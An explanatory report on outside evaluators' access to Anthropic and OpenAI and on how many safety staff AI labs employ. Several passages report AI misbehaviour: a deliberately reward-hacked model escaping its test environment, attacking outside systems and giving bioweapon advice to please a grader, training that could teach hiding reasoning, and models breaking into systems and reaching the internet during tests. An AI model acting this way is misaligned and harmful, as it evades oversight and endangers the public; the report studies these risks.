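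The company also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently in large banks.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doesn't think the comparison with bank examiners works, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people will use most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. He says they may find faults in the areas they reach but have nothing to say about the rest. Another security specialist, John Strand, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

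The first large test of the terms came on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. October's announcement had limited redactions to narrow categories, but for this assessment Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could have helped other developers move faster.

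METR disclosed this and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is a clear improvement on the June terms because readers know how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, so a second team might have read it differently.

METR's independence is also incomplete. It takes no payment for risk assessments, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that labs give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it doesn't need the labs' money, but it still needs their permission to assess them, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

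Labs worry that an evaluator's staff could take secrets to a rival or have them stolen. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An outside team with deep access to several labs would be an attractive target, so evaluators need good security staff too.

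### The narrower arrangements at OpenAI

In September, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research is to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce is to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire is to study models' internal workings during training.

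The table compares two of these agreements with the earlier ones.

| Assessor | People and time | What they can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | A broad summary, without revealing redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk assessors can | Findings, and objections to redactions |
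| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, with an account of how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests, approved staff | Findings, except on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR can set its own priorities within its one training run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had asked for more than this, namely a broad survey of misalignment. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to contracted technical help than to an inspection.

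In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of all four choices and is glad the assessments are happening, but says they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor with that task could have examined, for example, whether the partial pause on Astra met the framework's requirement to halt development.

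The limits on assessors' conversations with employees may matter more than those on access to files. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help an assessor find blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

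An engineer who wants to tell Apollo that a manager dismissed an alarm can't do so without OpenAI learning of the approach. Even after a permitted conversation, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from false rumours, but also give it advance notice of the complaints it would least want published.

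OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Korbak, who was the outside researchers' technical contact in the summer, thinks the company wants to quietly abandon Altman's promise. A wider second phase would be good evidence that he is wrong. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence releases.

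### What evaluators can't do for employees

An employee can fix a fault the day they find it, argue against a launch before executives have decided, and notice over months that a team has stopped asking awkward questions. An evaluator on a six-week contract can do little of this. METR also can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, so it can't easily judge the kind of design change that worried Balesni and Korbak. By contrast, they could object to such a change while it was still under discussion.

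Outside evaluators' main advantage is that they can publish unwelcome findings without asking a manager. METR can reveal that Anthropic removed most of its best evidence, while an Anthropic researcher who thought the redactions were excessive would probably have to complain internally. Evaluators also don't lose a salary or shares if the lab dislikes their report, though they may not be invited back.

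Neither group works well without the other. Outside assessors facing millions of internal records need employees to tell them where to look, and they can repeat employees' warnings that have been ignored. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would burden a lab very little and let it protect its designs, and employees would not have to guess which conversations might end their careers.

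## How many people do this work, and why it may be too few

An employee can warn an auditor about a problem only if somebody at the lab has had time to notice it. Critics often say labs employ too few people for this work, but "understaffed" can mean three things. A lab may have safety posts it can't fill. It may have filled every post and still lack the people to keep its own promises. Or it may have all the staff it wants, but fewer than would be best for everyone else.

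Long vacancies and frequently declined offers would suggest that a lab is struggling to fill safety posts. Backlogs and broken commitments would suggest that it has taken on more than its staff can handle. The hardest claim to test is that society needs more safety staff, because it depends on how much harm another employee would prevent and how much of that harm would fall on people outside the company.

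### Counting people, adverts and papers

The labs don't say how many people they employ on safety, so Olson (2026) used an outside estimate in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff doing safety-related work. It found 373 people working on safety full time at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to the full column, republished in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees, so these people made up at most 3.4 percent of staff.

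Glass.ai found 119 of the 373 at Anthropic. The company had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), which would mean about 5 percent of its staff worked on safety.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty programmes. It also included people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, which is important work but mostly unrelated to catastrophes. But it could find only people who had left a public trace, and security engineers have good reasons not to describe their work online.

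OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the figures were too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. A lab might not want spies to know the size of its security team, but it could publish a single total without revealing much. Outsiders have no good figure for security or policy staff, because Glass.ai's total doesn't separate them.

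Job adverts are easier to count. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the labs' openings in early March for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Sales and related work made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent. Research made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Those figures include research that makes models more powerful, so safety research must have had a smaller share. At OpenAI in September, the Safety Systems and Alignment departments had just under 2 percent of openings.

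As Denain and Hutcheson point out, adverts show which roles a company wants to fill, not who already works there. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and one advert can lead to ten hires or none. A rising share for sales also doesn't mean a lab is hiring fewer people for other work. Suppose a lab goes from 100 openings, 17 in sales, to 300 openings, 93 in sales. The sales share rises from 17 to 31 percent, but other openings also rise, from 83 to 207.

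Publication counts are an even worse guide to how many people work on safety, because labs publish a lot of their safety research but keep secret much of what they learn about making frontier models more powerful. Suppose 10 of a lab's 100 researchers work on safety and publish eight papers a year between them, while the other 90 also publish eight and keep the rest of their results private. Half of the lab's papers would then be about safety, even though only a tenth of its researchers work on it.

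The share also depends on which publications someone counts. Anthropic puts some of its research on a separate Alignment Science blog, so a count of only its main site's posts would miss it. Google DeepMind publishes on subjects such as protein folding, which lowers the safety share of its papers but doesn't indicate how much of its language model research concerns safety.

### Who counts as safety staff

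The definition of safety work can change the headcount more than any counting error. The table illustrates this with an invented lab of 1,000 employees, adding one group to the count at a time.

| Who counts | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 20 | 2% |
| Also evaluators and staff who apply release rules | 35 | 3.5% |
| Also security, misuse and policy staff | 100 | 10% |
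| Also staff who handle ordinary product harms | 140 | 14% |
| Also 60 engineers who spend a quarter of their time on safeguards | 200 | 20% |

A critic could truthfully say that 2 percent of this lab's staff work on safety, and a spokesperson that 20 percent do. Counting hours instead of people would lower the spokesperson's figure to 15.5 percent, because the 60 part-time engineers do as much safety work as 15 full-time ones.

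Glass.ai's definition was closest to the fourth row, since it covered security and users' mental health as well as alignment. A narrow definition therefore can't explain its low result. Either the labs employed few such people, or the public sources missed many of them.

Researchers who count the whole field have the same difficulty. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* listed one research centre as having 25 full-time staff, but a commenter who worked there thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was specifically about governing very powerful AI. The commenter also couldn't see why the analysis included Google DeepMind's governance staff but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

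Anthropic uses between 6 and 12 percent of its computing power for safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. That is a larger share than Glass.ai found for staff, but the two aren't comparable, because a lab could run monitors on every conversation and still have nobody free to investigate the alarms.

### Are there posts the labs can't fill?

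Anthropic's prospectus calls competition for qualified employees exceptionally intense, and the company had more than 600 open roles in November 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Those openings don't by themselves show a severe shortage, because at its recent rate of growth Anthropic could fill 600 posts in less than two months, if each advert leads to one hire. It had 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so it had added about 3,000 in nine months, or more than 330 a month.

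The openings are therefore what one would expect from a company growing very fast. There could still be a shortage in particular specialties, because a lab might fill a sales post in a week but spend a year looking for a hardware security expert. The total doesn't separate safety posts from the rest or show how long each post has been open.

A better-documented vacancy was at OpenAI, which went about ten months without a permanent head of preparedness. It found one within about two months of advertising the job, so it had probably left the post empty by choice rather than because it couldn't find anyone.

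### Work that outgrew the people doing it

There is stronger evidence that Anthropic has sometimes had too few people to meet its own standards, and much of it comes from Anthropic itself. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a backlog in checking reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. A model may learn to cheat in a flawed environment. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each one.

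By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and problems were appearing faster than staff could fix them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised a model for its written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its thinking. In April, the company froze changes to the environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments then in use.

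Anthropic also ran an experiment that suggests why the checking matters. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. None of the released models they tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. The researchers picked only flawed environments, so this is an extreme case, but it connects a shortage of checking to the kind of behaviour that could cause a catastrophe.

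More people might not have solved the whole problem. In some cases, reviewers looked at a flagged environment and wrongly dismissed the warning as a false alarm. Overwork makes that mistake more likely, but so do poor instructions or a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

Other lapses are harder to interpret. For about eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In July, the company disclosed break-ins by its models, the first of which it had taken about three months to find. Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Both lapses might have happened because everyone was too busy to check, or because everyone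 assumed the safeguards were working, which a bigger team could also do.

The evidence about OpenAI comes from outside the company. After the departures of 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended that OpenAI "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of outside testers. OpenAI may have rebuilt its team, or automation and outside help may have made up for the missing people. Ranking first for risk assessment also doesn't mean that the company has enough alignment researchers or security engineers.

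There is no formula for how many employees a lab needs to keep its promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and says many will need large efforts across the company. Most of the evidence of a shortage comes from Anthropic because it has published so much about its own failures. Other labs may have longer backlogs that they haven't described.

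### The lab pays and others benefit

Even a lab that keeps every promise may employ fewer safety staff than would be best for society. The usual economic explanation is that the lab pays the whole cost of caution but gets only part of the benefit.

TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts the company's average personnel cost at about $322,000 per employee for a recent quarter, or $1.3 million a year, most of it in shares. Suppose one more safety employee at that price would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. Suppose also that the catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, of which the lab would bear $500 billion. The employee would then be worth $10 million a year to the world but only $500,000 to the lab. Executives who considered only the company's losses wouldn't hire that person, even though doing so would make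 everyone else much better off.

If this explanation is right, we would expect labs to hire more readily for jobs that protect the company's own property than for jobs that protect the public. Anthropic's largest known transfer of engineers fits this prediction, because they moved to security, reliability and privacy, which all matter to paying customers. But nobody can test the prediction properly without separate figures for each kind of job. A law that made labs pay for much more of the damage they caused would provide a better test. If labs hired no more safety staff after it passed, the explanation would look weak.

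Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are not legally bound to put shareholders first. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. This allows the company to hire people whose work won't bring in enough money to cover their cost, but it doesn't require a particular number of them.

Comparisons with other dangerous industries suggest that labs do too little. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson, in his essay on leaving OpenAI, wrote that labs develop AI with "far less redundancy and rigor" than the nuclear and aviation industries. Redundancy takes people, because somebody has to repeat a check a colleague has made. But those industries learned which checks they needed from many accidents over several decades.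 AI companies could copy the principle of checking everything twice and still not know how many people it would take.

### What rivals do to a lab that slows down

Competition may also keep safety teams small, because a researcher who moves to safety is no longer improving the next model. Amodei warned in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it successfully uses AI to build better AI.

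Recent events suggest that the penalty for slowing down may be smaller than executives fear. On 30 November, Anthropic said it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had been public for less than two weeks, and other news may have moved the price, so this is only weak evidence that investors like delays, though it is better evidence that they didn't panic.

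Customers matter more than one day's share price. Anthropic paused most new product features in the spring of 2026, and its revenue still grew 45 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz considered that growth disappointing for the company, but he blamed unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, not the pause. If labs that slow down keep their customers over a year or two, fear of rivals will be a weak reason to keep a safety team small. Executives may still act on that fear because they have to decide before they know what customers will do.

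### Scarce skills and large salaries

Labs may want more safety staff than they can find. Some recruit from one another, which moves the shortage from one lab to another without reducing it. Andrea Vallone, who founded a safety research team at OpenAI, joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her new manager, Jan Leike, made the same move in 2024.

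Labs also recruit from universities and government. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim lists economists and philosophers who have recently joined Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in those fields. He worries that labs are absorbing the independent experts best placed to criticise them. Hiring these experts can fill a lab's own shortage but leave too few at the institutions that are supposed to check its work.

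The skills shortage is probably real for some jobs and exaggerated for others. RAND's fourth security level requires experience of state-level attacks, which a lab can't teach in a few months. But OpenAI's adverts for safety researchers don't require previous safety work, and Anthropic found that ordinary product engineers could do much of what its security team needed. If labs could regularly retrain engineers to do a job well in a few months, a lack of skills wouldn't explain a lasting shortage of people in that job.

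Good security engineers could also work for banks, software companies or defence contractors, but pay is unlikely to put them off the richest labs. Anthropic's base salaries for staff software engineers run from $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal, with shares on top. These figures are not specifically for security staff. Some experts may also refuse because of the hours, the restrictions or the location. Data on rejected offers would show whether pay is the problem. If candidates turn down offers that pay as much as their alternatives, higher salaries won't help much.

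The shares could eventually create a different problem by making employees rich enough to leave. About 5,100 of Anthropic's employees, or 96 percent, hold shares worth more than $1 million, according to estimates in Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, and 600 of them hold more than $100 million. An expert on private company shares quoted in the same article says that few leave for now, because they know how much they would give up.

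### People who stay away or leave

Some people who worry about catastrophes refuse to work at a lab. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes a complaint to 80,000 Hours that its job board advertised posts at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about the companies' past behaviour. Others join and then resign. When Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team in February 2026, he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Mint.

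Public resignations are a poor measure of how many people leave. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported estimates by the venture capital firm SignalFire that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its recent hires over two years, Google DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent. These figures cover all kinds of employees and predate the protests of 2026. They suggest that OpenAI had more trouble keeping people, but not that safety concerns were the reason.

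A reputation for caution can also attract staff. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's post on the November essay, Amodei says many candidates chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz sensibly warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

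Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that labs fear losing staff and applicants. If he is right, people who refuse to join a lab have some influence over it, even though they leave it with fewer concerned employees. Finding out how much refusals matter would require asking candidates anonymously why they turned down safety jobs. If most preferred another lab, principled refusal would explain very little of the industry-wide shortage.

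### Growth that outruns hiring

Rapid growth can make a safety team too small even if nobody leaves. Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, according to The Information, and had about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's account of the prospectus. RAND's benchmark for the size of a security team at its third security level is 24 people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger. By that benchmark, a company of 300 would need 24 security staff, and a company of 940 would need 47.

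| Date | Anthropic's staff | Security team under RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 24 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 24 |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | 47 |
| End of 2025 | About 2,300 | 115 |
| 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | 265 |

Under this benchmark, Anthropic would have needed 115 security staff at the end of 2025, almost as many people as Glass.ai later found there in all safety jobs combined. To keep meeting it, Anthropic would have had to more than double that team in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic hasn't promised to meet the benchmark, and the real size of its security team isn't public.

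New employees also need time to learn. In September, more than half of Anthropic's staff had been there less than nine months. Experienced colleagues have to train them, which temporarily leaves less time for other work. Newcomers also may not know which old systems are fragile or whom to ask about a strange alarm.

The work has grown faster than the staff. In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, because the company's models now write most of it. If the number of engineers has grown in line with total staff since the end of 2024, the company is producing about 250 times as much code, and no company could hire human reviewers fast enough to keep up.

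Growth is the best supported of these explanations, because Anthropic has described falling behind in checking environments and defending its systems. The explanation would be less convincing if growth slowed and the backlogs remained. But a lab chooses how fast to grow. Anthropic could have created fewer environments or hired reviewers first, and its freeze in April shows that it could stop. Growth may therefore be how commercial pressure produces the shortage, rather than a separate cause.

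### Why a small safety team might be enough

Labs answer that much of the work happens outside safety teams. Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". This is reasonable, because the engineer who builds a system can often make it safer with less effort than a specialist who arrives later. But outsiders can't check how much safety work these teams do. An engineer whose manager wants a product finished may spend very little time on safety, even if the company says everyone is responsible for it.

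Small teams can also do important work. Olson treats the fact that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, as a sign that the company spends too little on safety. But she also mentions that about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the protein research that won a Nobel Prize. A document or a discovery may need only a few very good people, but monitoring and security depend much more on the number of staff, because people have to cover the night shifts and read each report.

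AI now does part of this work. Automated researchers have already beaten human ideas on narrow alignment problems, though Anthropic cautions that its experiment covered narrower failures than those in real products and may have missed damage to the models' other abilities. AI can also do monitoring at a scale people can't. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in September 2026, or almost six for each employee.

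The number of people needed depends mostly on how many of the monitors' alerts require a person. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents produces one alert a day and each alert takes a person ten minutes. That is 5,000 hours of work a day, enough for 625 people working eight-hour days. If AI can settle 99 percent of the alerts correctly, seven people could handle the rest. A small improvement in the monitors can therefore help more than hiring hundreds of people, but a small error can do as much harm, because no person sees the alerts that AI wrongly dismisses.

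Outside assessors add a little capacity. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which amounts to two person-years of work. That may be enough to find an important flaw, but not to run a monitoring system.

### Moving 150 engineers

Anthropic provides the best example of a lab moving people quickly. In early April 2026, after its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic didn't disclose the move until 31 August.

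More people moved than Glass.ai had found in all of Anthropic's safety jobs weeks earlier. A headcount in March would therefore have missed most of the people improving the company's defences in May. Anthropic also acted before the July disclosures, when no public scandal was forcing it to.

But the list of improvements suggests that some of the work was overdue. Staff reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights, set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and retired old configurations. Anthropic explains that Claude Mythos Preview had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that the company's use of AI agents had grown enormously, which accounts for the urgency. The weights were already worth stealing in 2025, though, and a larger permanent security team might have made these changes then.

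The effort also overlooked tests run by outside partners, and Anthropic's models reached the internet during those tests. The company was already moving 150 engineers, so it could have spared a few to check the partners' tests. The checks were missed because nobody had put them on the list, which is a reason to employ people whose job is to look for neglected risks.

Anthropic has since moved more staff into this work. By the end of November, it had transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's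 risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. Anthropic's choice to move these staff left fewer people for their previous work, but it was easier to make because the company had postponed the next model's training, which freed some of the people who would have worked on it.

The 18,000 issues may not reflect neglect. Amodei says that AI is finding flaws on this scale across the industry, and earlier security teams couldn't have found so many by hand. But two large transfers in eight months suggest that Anthropic's permanent safety and security teams were too small for the standards it now wants to meet. If the extra work was only a temporary surge, the transferred staff should be able to return to their old jobs without the backlogs coming back. If they can't, Anthropic will have to make their new jobs permanent or hire others to do them.
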